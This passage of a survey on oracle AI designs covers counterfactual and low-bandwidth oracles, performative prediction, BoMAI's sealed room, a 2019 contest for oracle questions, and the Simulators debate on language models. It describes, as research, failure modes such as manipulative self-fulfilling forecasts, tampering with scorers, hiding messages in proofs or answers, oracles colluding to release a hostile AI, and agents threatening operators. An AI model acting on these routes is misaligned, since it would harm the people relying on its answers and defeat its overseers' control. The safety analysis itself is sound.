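The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the managers do read it. To show the difference this makes, Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small simulation in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If the prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction.

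If a company would earn 6 when the oracle says nothing, a well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once that prediction is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the prediction is too low. A prediction p that stayed correct after publication would satisfy p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

The network learned only from erasure events. As these accumulated, its average squared error on unread predictions fell to zero. Its error on published predictions could not, because a perfectly trained network predicts the profit a company makes when the prediction goes unread, and the profit is always 30% higher when the prediction is published. If the questions cover all the companies evenly, the average squared error on published predictions is about 19, a typical miss of about 4.4. The simulation illustrates what the oracle predicts, but it does not test the design's safety,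 since this network could not have manipulated anyone.

The prediction of 10.5 is self-fulfilling: it comes true, wholly or partly, because people learned of it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would choose it. That would be harmless here, because only one prediction stays true once published and it leaves the company richer. But in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company collapses, and the system is rewarded for being right.

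### Incentive without ability

Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer was correct. They prove that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward after removing the links that carry information the agent does not need. The ordinary system therefore has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do so.

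The counterfactual oracle never has an arrow from its answer to the world and an arrow from the world to its reward at the same time. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the world doesn't affect the reward. When nobody reads it, the reward depends on the world, but the answer doesn't affect the world.

This result depends on the diagram being accurate. Everitt and colleagues mention that somebody made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves, and an agent might use a similar trick to change its own reward. If an oracle's answer could corrupt the automatic scorer, the diagram would be missing an arrow, and the proof would not apply to the real machine.

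An oracle with no motive to manipulate people can still influence events. A counterfactual oracle might honestly report a 30% chance that a bank will fail if nobody reads its answer. If thousands of customers then read the answer and withdrew their savings, the bank would fail, even though the oracle gained nothing from the panic.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Social scientists had argued for decades about whether a public forecast could ever be right, since people might react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication. In the company example, that forecast is 10.5. Machine-learning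 researchers took up the subject in 2020 under the name "performative prediction".

Even an unsophisticated AI can have this effect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice in five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's prediction method stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the AI was improving.

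A machine that does optimise its score can do much more harm. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use this probability to decide whether to withdraw their money. The researchers choose a formula for the readers' reactions under which only three predictions, 10%, 60% and 90%, stay true once published. They call these fixed points and treat them as the honest answers.

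Suppose the newspaper scores its AI by 1 − 2(1 − x)², where x is the probability that the AI assigned to whatever then happened. Complete certainty earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. This is a proper scoring rule, so it would reward honesty if the prediction didn't affect the outcome. An honest prediction of 10% earns 0.82 on average. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the true chance of one is 94.6% under the formula, and the average score rises to 0.89, the highest that any announcement can earn. An AI that maximised this score would therefore make a bank run almost certain when it could have left the risk at 10%, and it would also overstate the risk.

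Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest prediction can score higher than an honest one, even when only one prediction is honest. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring prediction is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. When there are only two possible outcomes and the influence of predictions has a known limit, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but it must penalize the same mistake enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can always keep the error small.

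They also describe ways of training an AI that avoid the problem. The developers repeatedly adjust the prediction to fit the outcomes that the last prediction produced, without giving the AI credit for changing those outcomes. If the bank's AI starts at 50%, these adjustments take it down to 10%, and if it starts at 70%, they take it up to 90%. Both results are honest, and the AI does not choose between them to improve its score. But the bank's chance of survival then depends on where the training happened to start.

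Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways developers might end up with an AI that exploits its influence on outcomes, even if they never meant to reward it for doing so. A trained model might learn to search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep the most accurate models, and so favour those that make their own predictions come true. Or a model trained only on past events might continue to optimise for accuracy in a setting where it can affect what happens. Proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict, Hudson points out, so all these models might push the world towards being more predictable. Hudson adds that, because dead people are much more predictable than living ones, this could threaten human existence in the worst case.

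One possible remedy is to ask the AI what would happen under each available action and then choose one. Each prediction already assumes a particular action, so people's response can't make it wrong. But the AI can still influence which action people choose. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, people choose the better action and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, people choose the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

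Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and rewarding each one only for how much it outperforms the others. An easier question then raises every predictor's score equally, so none gains from steering people towards it. Hudson proves that people using a suitable decision rule can then identify the action they most prefer, assuming that all the predictors have the true probabilities. However, the competition cancels only gains in accuracy. Under the pessimistic model of 2017, the predictors would also gain from being released, and they could still cooperate to achieve that.

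Heitzig raises a different objection to counterfactual questions. People who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a prediction that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. But an oracle that must give an answer that stays true once people read it may have several to choose from, and choosing among them gives it power over what happens. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range of values selected by a fixed mathematical rule, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, one end of the range is the outcome if the oracle says nothing. The other is the outcome people would reach if they started there and kept updating the prediction. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the prediction, the range is 6 to 10.5, as long as publishing a range does not provoke a more extreme reaction than publishing a single value within it.

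The range can be too wide to help. In Heitzig's main example, the founder of a new company asks how likely it is to succeed, and the predictions that stay true are 10%, 80% and 90%. The version of the rule that treats all three alike gives an answer of 10% to 90%. The oracle would also have to know how people would react to every range it might report, but it can observe their reaction only to the one it does report.

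Other researchers have tried to remove the motive without hiding any answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of the answers it gives in use. This "disinterested" predictor is part of the Scientist AI proposal.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

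Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. The answer e is not on the list, so the oracle cannot give it even if it has a motive to. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". Designers who want more variety could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably.

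People read every answer this oracle gives, so they can judge each one themselves and use it for training. Suppose an investor gives it a list of ten companies and asks whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank. The reward is 1 if the oracle's choice comes first, 0.56 if it comes fifth and 0 if it comes last.

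The judgement can even be subjective. A research funder could ask the oracle which project on a list is the most promising, fund that project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. A counterfactual oracle would need a machine to make that comparison.

But the low-bandwidth oracle does have an incentive to make its answers come true. If investors rush to buy whatever shares it names, it can name almost any company and be right. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same when the oracle's answer is published. The investor could follow this advice by keeping the oracle's choice private and buying only a few shares.

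The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle gains nothing from what happens after the current question. Otherwise it could spread a plan over many questions, giving answers that are each on the approved list but together might lead people to release it.

The same danger arises when people use several oracles at once. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe. Five bits allow 32 messages, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They would then have checked the 32 possible messages for each half, but not the 1,024 combinations. Similarly, each of 32 cleaning products might be safe on its own, but mixing bleach with ammonia would produce a poisonous gas.

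If people can check and reward the first half of an answer before they ask for the second, the first oracle has no reason to contribute to a dangerous message. But each oracle can supply its part of a message that frees them both, possibly without communicating, if people can judge the answer only once they have both halves. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise using this design for problems that split into small questions whose answers people can check one at a time.

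This limits the oracle to answers that people have already put on the list. The bulldozer firm could ask which of its twelve blade designs is best, but not for a thirteenth design or an explanation. Lists also quickly become too long to check. At one minute per message, a person working without a break would need about 17 hours to review every possible ten-bit message and two years to review every possible twenty-bit message. Twenty bits is roughly the information in a short phrase.

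### An agent in a sealed room

Neither of these designs allows a long conversation in which the oracle learns from a person's replies. BoMAI, the design proposed in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), is meant to allow one without giving the machine a reason to seek power. It puts the person in the box with the machine.

A computer running an agent shares a sealed, one-door room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a time limit, but the operator can leave sooner by pressing a button. This ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining time. The agent maximizes only its reward in the current episode, and nothing it does can affect the outside world until that episode is over. It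 would therefore gain no reward from persuading the operator to do something for it outside the room, such as building a robot army.

The agent starts out knowing very little. In some episodes, it hands control to a human mentor, who chooses what it prints, and it learns from the results. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, so it calls on the mentor less often over time.

Cohen and colleagues noticed a flaw in the simple argument for safety. The agent has to work out where its rewards come from, and two theories could fit everything it has seen. One is that its reward is the number the operator types. The other is that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. An agent that believed the second theory could be right about everything that had happened so far, yet it might trick the operator into arranging for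 someone to tamper with the memory later.

Their solution makes the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each theory is a computer program, and its initial probability is multiplied by a factor β for every extra unit of memory it uses during an episode. If β is one half, a program that needs ten more units starts out about a thousand times less likely. A program that tracks how the agent's actions affect the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens, so the agent should come to favour the second, harmless theory.

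They prove that the agent earns at least as much reward as the human mentor would, apart from a gap that shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. They also prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, the agent will, after some point, always plan with a theory in which outside events cannot affect its current rewards.

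Both results assume that the true description of the world is among the programs the agent considers. To make sure of this, the agent has to consider so many programs that no real computer could run it. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" and offer it as a theoretical model that later, practical systems might imitate. The safety result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one.

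In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) look for evidence for the assumption about memory on a public leaderboard of programs that play simple games and control simulated robots. For each of ten tasks, they list the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries. The networks tend to be larger for tasks that take more numbers to describe. But two walking tasks that both take 24 numbers have networks 400 and 1,600 units wide, so size also depends on how hard the task is. They acknowledge that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

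The word "asymptotically" in the title of their 2019 paper is an important qualification, because the proof covers only what happens eventually and gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely if the mentor demonstrates it many times, but they have not proved it.

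The agent also has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and ask again. Their reasoning holds only if people can check the answer and undo its effects, a condition that also applies to the questions the 2012 study recommended. They are more concerned that the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think this threat would be weak, because the agent could carry it out only through the operator, who could avoid the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

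The sealed room limits the agent's uses because the operator has to decide on the reward before leaving. A counterfactual oracle's answer can be scored a year later against the firm's accounts, but the agent's operator can't test a new blade at the quarry before scoring the design. The agent therefore suits problems whose answers a person can judge without leaving the room. On other problems, it will learn to produce whatever looks best to the operator in the room.

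In 2021 Cohen and colleagues suggested two variants that might give more correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the agent tries to improve the operator's forecasts. The operator states how likely some event is at the end of an episode, and the agent's goal is for that number to score well against what it predicts will happen. The agent makes this prediction without considering that its actions might change the result, so it has no reason to try to make the event happen and does best by teaching the operator something true. Cohen and colleagues warn that this version still needs the sealed room, because otherwise the agent might try to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

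## The 2019 contest for questions to ask an oracle

The two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017 restrict what people can ask as well as what an oracle can gain. In the summer of 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes to find out how much useful work an oracle could still do under those restrictions. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) invited readers of LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, to suggest questions that would get information out of an oracle without increasing risk.

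Entrants had to choose either the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, or the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. They could post as many entries as they liked until 31 August ended in every time zone. The best question for each design would win $350, and Armstrong set aside $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

After seeing the first entries, Armstrong added a rule that entrants had to specify how long each episode would last and how to calculate the oracle's score by the end of it. Six days before the deadline, he complained in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (Armstrong, 2019) that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs, and reminded them that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. He didn't enforce this strictly, since both winning entries for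 the low-bandwidth oracle relied on human judgement.

Armstrong (2020) announced the winners the following June in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* and apologized for the delay. Several of the winners had entered under forum names.

| Prize | Winner | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | The most useful ways of speeding up difficult human work by asking what people would have achieved |
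| $350, low-bandwidth oracle (shared) | Wei Dai and William_S | Dai's idea for predicting crime and William_S's for criticising plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw in oracles whose prediction periods overlap |
| $50 | Evan Hubinger | Using oracles for "iterated amplification and distillation" |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's idea that helped Armstrong understand both Christiano's approach and his own |
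| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was, which Armstrong found fascinating but could not make precise |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A very thorough outline of the issues around oracles |

### Asking for work that people would have done

Armstrong gave Dai the counterfactual prize for any one of several entries. In the simplest, people ask the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum during some future period, such as the five best posts of the next three months. The oracle writes five articles, and in 999 cases out of 1,000, researchers can immediately read what they would otherwise have spent three months writing.

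In the remaining case, an erasure event hides the articles. The researchers then have to work for three months as they would have without an oracle, and they must not ask another oracle the same question. At the end, a program finds the five posts with the most votes from the forum's readers and measures how closely the oracle's articles resemble them. The oracle receives a higher reward for a closer resemblance.

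If an answer is erased, these researchers lose only their head start, because they would have done the work anyway. As soon as they have read the first answer, they can ask about the following three months. Forty rounds would cover ten years of research, with a 96% chance that no answer is erased, though any mistakes in one round would carry over into the next.

The method takes more human time when the oracle predicts work that people would not otherwise do. Another entrant wanted the oracle to predict the conclusions they would reach after working on a problem for ten years. With one erasure per thousand questions, the average work per answer is a thousandth of ten years, or less than four days. But the oracle learns only from erasures, so giving it a hundred scores would take about 100,000 questions and a thousand years of actual thinking. The method would save a lot of time with an oracle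 that already predicts people well, but it is a hopeless way to train one from scratch. People must also be willing to do the work. If the oracle predicts that they will lose interest after a month, its best answer is whatever they would have written by then.

Dai thought the forum question was safe because the oracle would only show researchers posts similar to those they would have written themselves. For the same reason, it would save them time but not give them ideas beyond human ability. People later asked language models for much the same thing.

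Dai also saw a weakness in the program that measures resemblance. If that program is a trained model, the oracle might write text that exploits its flaws, and people might have to fall back on a cruder measure. Chris Leong, another participant, asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate readers. Dai suggested using a private forum within a research team. The oracle's uncertainty about what people will write is also a problem. If the researchers might find either of two proofs, the text that best resembles both on average might not contain a complete version of either.

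In another entry, Dai extended the question to any future newspaper or journal, which might help people prepare for disasters. He warned that the answers could give them a false sense of security, because the oracle cannot earn a reward for predicting a disaster that destroys it or its scoring system, and so would leave such disasters out.

### Searching for crimes and for flaws

In Dai's winning low-bandwidth entry, the police ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Each permitted answer gives a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. If the police find enough evidence, they search more intrusively and reward the oracle according to how serious a crime they uncover. Dai suggested that a government could use this to run a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to prevent threats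 to human survival.

This list of answers is long. Squares ten metres across would divide the world's land into about 1.5 trillion locations, and with eight kinds of place to search, each answer would carry about 43 bits. Nobody could review so many answers individually, so people would have to decide that every answer of this form was safe. But 33 bits are enough to identify one person among eight billion, so the oracle could send the police after anyone. It would get the most reward for exposing serious crimes, but it could also consider the possible consequences of each search.

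William_S's entry is much closer to the original design. In it, a team has a plan for building a safe AI and a list of 32 possible problems with the plan. The oracle picks one problem, which takes five bits, and a random device picks another. The team spends two weeks on each, judges which was more useful to think about, and rewards the oracle if its choice wins. Finding a fatal flaw would count as very useful. An oracle that chose at random would win half the time.

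Bostrom's similar proposal had let an untrusted oracle describe a flaw in up to twenty words. Here the team has written every possible answer, so the oracle can't add an argument of its own, but it also can't name a problem that nobody listed. The method is inefficient because half of the team's time goes to the random choice. The team might also prefer the line of thought that feels more productive. In the comments on *Contest*, an entrant with a similar proposal admitted that it would reward apparent insight rather than actual insight. The reply was that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure actual insight.

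### Letting people consult the oracle

Dai's forum question can't produce work much better than people would have done. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tried to get around this limit with a version of iterated amplification and distillation, in which a system learns to imitate a person who can consult it. As the system improves, so do the person's answers, which gives the system better answers to imitate.

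Suppose the bulldozer firm asks whether to change the steel in its blades. In an erasure event, an engineer answers the question without seeing the oracle's answer, but can ask the oracle smaller questions, such as how quickly the new steel wears in wet clay. The answer to each smaller question has its own chance of being erased, in which case a person answers that question in the same way. An automated system, such as a language model, then compares the engineer's answer with the hidden one, and the oracle's penalty depends on how much the two differ. The oracle therefore learns to predict what an engineer who can consult an oracle would conclude.

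But the engineer reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions, and Dai asked whether the oracle might word them to make the engineer's final answer easier to predict. Another participant described an extreme case, in which the oracle answers every question with an argument that persuades the reader to repeat it, so the two answers match perfectly.

Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if erasures had hidden its answers to all the smaller questions too. With three smaller questions and independent one-in-a-thousand erasures, all four answers would be hidden once in a trillion times. He thought designers could make this more common by raising the chance of an erasure with each further question. Dai replied that people would then have to answer the whole tree of questions by hand. If each question led to three more, a tree with ten levels below the first question would contain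 more than 88,000 questions.

Hubinger next suggested subtracting from each answer's penalty the average penalty for the other answers in the tree. The adjusted penalties would always add up to zero, so making the engineer more predictable could not improve every answer's score at once. But he noticed that the subtraction might not affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's settings in the direction that reduces its penalty. Because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the answer being scored, the adjustments would be the same without it.

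Christiano, who had developed the amplification method, thought the smaller questions added no new danger. If the oracle cares only about its score on the current question, it has no reason to influence the others. If it cares about more than that, it could already use its answer to one ordinary question to make the next one easier. He called it "a doomed game" to infer how a system would behave from what would earn it a high reward. He wanted people to ask instead which systems training could produce and which of those it would select. Dai pointed out that this objection also applied to the contest, which had asked entrants to reason from incentives.

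### How many good questions there were

Entrants easily thought of valuable questions but struggled to say how to score the answers. One proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle what the most important question to ask was and how to win the contest, with each answer under 100 words. Someone replied that a low-bandwidth oracle needs a list of possible answers, and that putting such questions to a counterfactual oracle with unrestricted output would be highly dangerous. Another entrant wanted to ask, "What is good?" The reply was that the oracle would need a way to measure its performance, so its designers would have to define "good" first.

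Other entries called for answers that a machine could score, including forecasts for the public prediction site Metaculus, formal mathematical proofs and programs that play games. An oracle could do much better than people at these tasks. But it could also encode a hidden message in the unnecessary steps of a correct proof. One participant suggested accepting only the shortest proof, which would leave less room for such a message.

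The winning questions covered a wider range of problems, but people had to set the standard by doing the work themselves or judging the results. The oracle could save them time or direct their attention, but it had little reason to give an answer whose quality they could not recognise. The contest produced plenty of questions that seemed fairly safe, but few that would make full use of a superhuman mind on problems that a machine can't score. This is only weak evidence that such questions are rare, because the prizes were small and the contest lasted about two months. A fifth of the prize money went to cousin_it and Christiano for finding faults in other ideas, and cousin_it had concluded that people should not use high-bandwidth oracles.

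### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

The flaw cousin_it found came from their own idea. After an erasure, people would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, perhaps with lottery numbers or the location of a disaster, and the oracle would have to predict that message. But if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message instead. Even a perfectly honest oracle that predicted the message accurately would then pass it to readers in a world where the hostile AI did not yet exist, and the message might persuade them to build that AI.

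A single oracle could carry such a message back only a week. But if people started a new oracle every day, the oracles' prediction periods would overlap, and each oracle could pass the message to an earlier one. Cousin_it thought the message could travel back decades this way. Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to be willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain control of a world where the erasure had not happened.

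Participants also found a partial solution. If an oracle that predicts a week ahead has an erasure, people can stop using oracles for a week to prevent messages from passing along the chain. Insurance could compensate customers for the wait. But a hostile AI that arose during that week could still send a message back one step.

The bucket chain requires a hostile AI that somebody would have built anyway. Armstrong also worried that two oracles might themselves bring a hostile AI into existence through acausal trade. LessWrong's *acausal trade* describes this as two agents each predicting what the other wants and doing it, without communicating.

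Suppose two counterfactual oracles each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an erasure. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people still read the second's 999 times out of 1,000. The second oracle could therefore hide the design of an AI in the last digits of its forecast. That AI would give the first oracle a perfect score, and the first could do the same in return. Each would give up a little accuracy for the chance of a much larger reward.

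Armstrong considered building an oracle that takes into account only what its own answer causes. It would see no benefit in including its part of the design, because this could not change what the second oracle wrote. But other people might have built the second oracle, and that oracle could commit to including its part whatever happened. The resulting AI could then arrange events so that the first oracle would score best by including its part too.

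His remedy was for the oracle to reason in two steps. First, it assumes that it and anything else that reasons exactly as it does will give a fixed answer, such as a blank, and works out how the other oracle would then behave. The other oracle would gain nothing by helping a partner that returned a blank, so it would answer honestly. In the second step, the oracle takes that behaviour as given and chooses its own best answer, which is also honest.

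Armstrong acknowledged several weaknesses in this remedy. An earlier machine might have built the second oracle to include its part regardless, and the first oracle would need to recognise the trick. An oracle that reasoned this way would also prefer that any successor it designed reasoned differently. For low-bandwidth oracles, the remedy works only if they all answer at the same time. It also leaves open how to train a network to reason like this.

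### What training selects

Ten days after the contest closed, its eventual winner, Dai (2019), explained the counterfactual oracle in more ordinary terms, as a form of supervised learning, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, developers compare a system's outputs with correct answers, called labels, and adjust the system to reduce its errors. An erasure event turns the current question into a training example. The system's output must not influence the label, and the random choice of whether to use a question for training comes after the system has answered, so the answer can't depend on that choice. Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, had already agreed that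 a simple sequence predictor could replace the system of rewards.

This makes the design seem easier to build, but the labels are hard to keep independent. Suppose ten banks each have their own random device and an oracle that predicts the same share price. When one bank's forecast is erased, traders can almost always still see the other nine. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, oracles in this position would learn from one another's influence, and manipulative predictions could return. The banks could avoid this by sharing one random device, so that all their erasures happened together.

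A more basic difficulty is that training selects a system that scores well, but that system's goal may not be to predict accurately. Researchers call the task of matching the system's goal to the training goal "inner alignment". Dai listed inner alignment among the problems the design leaves unsolved, and thought it seemed wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "both safe and useful".

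Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected that an oracle might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that calculated its score. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not favour tampering, so the problem was one of inner alignment. Dai then compared two systems. One tries to make its forecast match the bulldozer firm's actual profit, and the other tries to make the scoring machine report a small error. If neither can tamper with the machine during training, they behave identically, so no scoring rule can distinguish them. Dai realised that even the first system could be dangerous, because it might change the profit to match its forecast. Designers would need a system that predicts as if it had no influence on the profit, even when it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

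Scoring each episode separately also doesn't guarantee that a system will optimize only for the current one. A commenter named Ofer imagined a training method that leaves a system unchanged when it succeeds and randomly resets all its settings when it fails. A system that succeeds 90% of the time would last ten episodes on average. One that also used each episode to make later ones easier, and so succeeded 99.9% of the time, would last a thousand. After a long time, developers would be much more likely to find the second kind.

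Ofer later accepted that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, though it might apply to methods that imitate evolution. Christiano said that most training methods in use roughly optimise the reward within each episode. Hubinger still thought it quite plausible that training would produce systems that optimise for later episodes, because such systems might be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai doubted that gradient descent would stop at such a system, but concluded that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should look for a general solution instead of trying to prevent each failure separately.

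## Language models as predictors and simulators, 2022 to 2023

Dai had described the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning. By 2022 several companies had trained systems in much the same way on a large part of the internet, though none had set out to build an oracle.

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The sentence "The answer is a question" supplies four training examples: "answer" follows "The", "is" follows "The answer", and so on. For each example, the training program adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next. The score is the logarithm of that probability, which is a proper scoring rule. The model can't improve its score by influencing anyone, because the text existed before training began.

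To produce text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A model with no further training answers a question only if an answer is a likely way for the document to continue. Users can make an answer more likely through the text they put before the question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that researchers in 2021 began the text with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, so that another helpful reply became the natural continuation.

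The most likely continuation of a prompt may still be false. Suppose most bulldozer operators on a web forum believe that a certain bearing needs grease once a week, while the manufacturer's tests show that it needs grease every day. Someone gives a model the prompt "Forum question: How often should I grease this bearing? Top reply:". A perfect predictor would write "once a week" even if it had been trained on the test results, because forum members would write that. If the prompt looked like the first page of the manufacturer's report, the same model would write "every day".

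### The essay "Simulators"

In September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a researcher who writes under the name janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. It drew on janus's long experience of writing with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. janus thought the usual categories, including Bostrom's four castes, gave people the wrong expectations of GPT. Scott Alexander, who introduced the essay to a wider audience on Astral Codex Ten, explained that the field's pioneers had deliberately started before there were any AIs worth aligning, so they had to speculate about what would motivate such AIs.

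GPT makes an odd agent because it has no settled goal. In a story about a smuggler and a customs officer, it will write a clever plan for each of them, and it will end the scene if such scenes usually end there, even though that ends both characters. If GPT's real goal were to predict well, one would expect it to write monotonous text to make its next predictions easier, or to resist being switched off. janus argued that training gives it no reason to do either. GPT does not generate text during this training, so it is never rewarded for making text more predictable. The argument holds only if training produces a system that just predicts. Whether it does is the inner alignment problem, which Dai and Hubinger had discussed in 2019.

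Calling GPT an oracle is also misleading, because an oracle should try to give true answers, while GPT is trained to produce realistic text, including realistic mistakes and fiction. A good prompt can make GPT behave like an oracle, but a bad answer may only mean the prompt was bad. janus cites a test in which rewriting the prompt as computer code increased GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists by 400%.

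Thinking of GPT as an oracle also encourages people to ask for the answer straight away. GPT can instead work through a problem at length, because each new token becomes part of the next prompt. janus considers asking it for an article from 2,000 years in the future that solves AI alignment. The model would have to write the solution in the order an article presents it, which is probably a poor order for working it out.

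People can use GPT as a tool or give it orders as if it were a genie, but janus saw these as only some of the many patterns it can continue. janus called GPT a "simulator", meaning a rule that can continue many kinds of text, and called the characters and processes that appear in the text "simulacra". janus compared the rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen, but nobody treats a failed exam as a test of the laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from one character in GPT's text does not show that GPT couldn't produce a character who would get it right.

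janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", according to which a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. This separates two things that earlier arguments about oracles had usually treated together. The rule may want nothing, while the character whose words it produces wants to get out of the box. A keeper who takes that character's advice could come to the same harm as if the machine itself had wanted to escape.

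The essay by janus argued that a predictor could far outperform the people or programs it learned from. It offered as the best example the Decision Transformer, a system that learns to play games and control simulated robots by predicting sequences of moves. According to janus, the system had matched the best methods after learning only from random moves. But a commenter who had run that experiment reported that with random data it reached just 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data.

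### Whether a predictor is a simulator

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published in April, Yudkowsky (2023) objected to this view as a whole. A person can write "3,551 = 53 × 67" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts the line from left to right gets 3,551 first and has to find its factors. With much larger primes, the line is still easy to write but extremely hard to predict.

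Yudkowsky thought that much of the internet resembles this line. Scientific papers report results that nobody could have predicted, and people spend hours polishing text that the model must predict one quick step at a time. Even human error is hard to predict. An actress who knows you well enough to guess your mistakes and act them out need not be as error-prone as you are. He concluded that the training task keeps rewarding greater intelligence well beyond the human level. He also thought it would be surprising if systems trained on such a different task ended up thinking like people.

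Several commenters agreed that performance on the task is not capped at human level but denied that this determines what GPTs are. A network can see many numbers listed with their factors during training without learning to factor large numbers. Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that knowing what a system learned to predict does not tell us how it makes the predictions. He argues that people are predictors too, of their next sensation, at the level of description where AI is a predictor of tokens.

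Whether Yudkowsky's objection defeats janus's account depends on what "simulate" means. A defender of *Simulators* distinguished two readings. In the first, the growing text is a small world, and GPT is the learned rule that moves it from one state to the next. In the second, GPT contains a working model of the Earth and runs it forward to predict what someone will type. The second reading is hard to believe, but janus's distinction between the rule and the characters doesn't depend on it.

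Another participant found the account nearly empty because it explains any statement from GPT-4 by supposing that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would make it. That is a fair complaint about explaining a single answer after the fact. The account is more useful for predicting what will change the answer. In the bearing example, someone using it would replace the forum with the manufacturer's report.

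### Asking what people would have written

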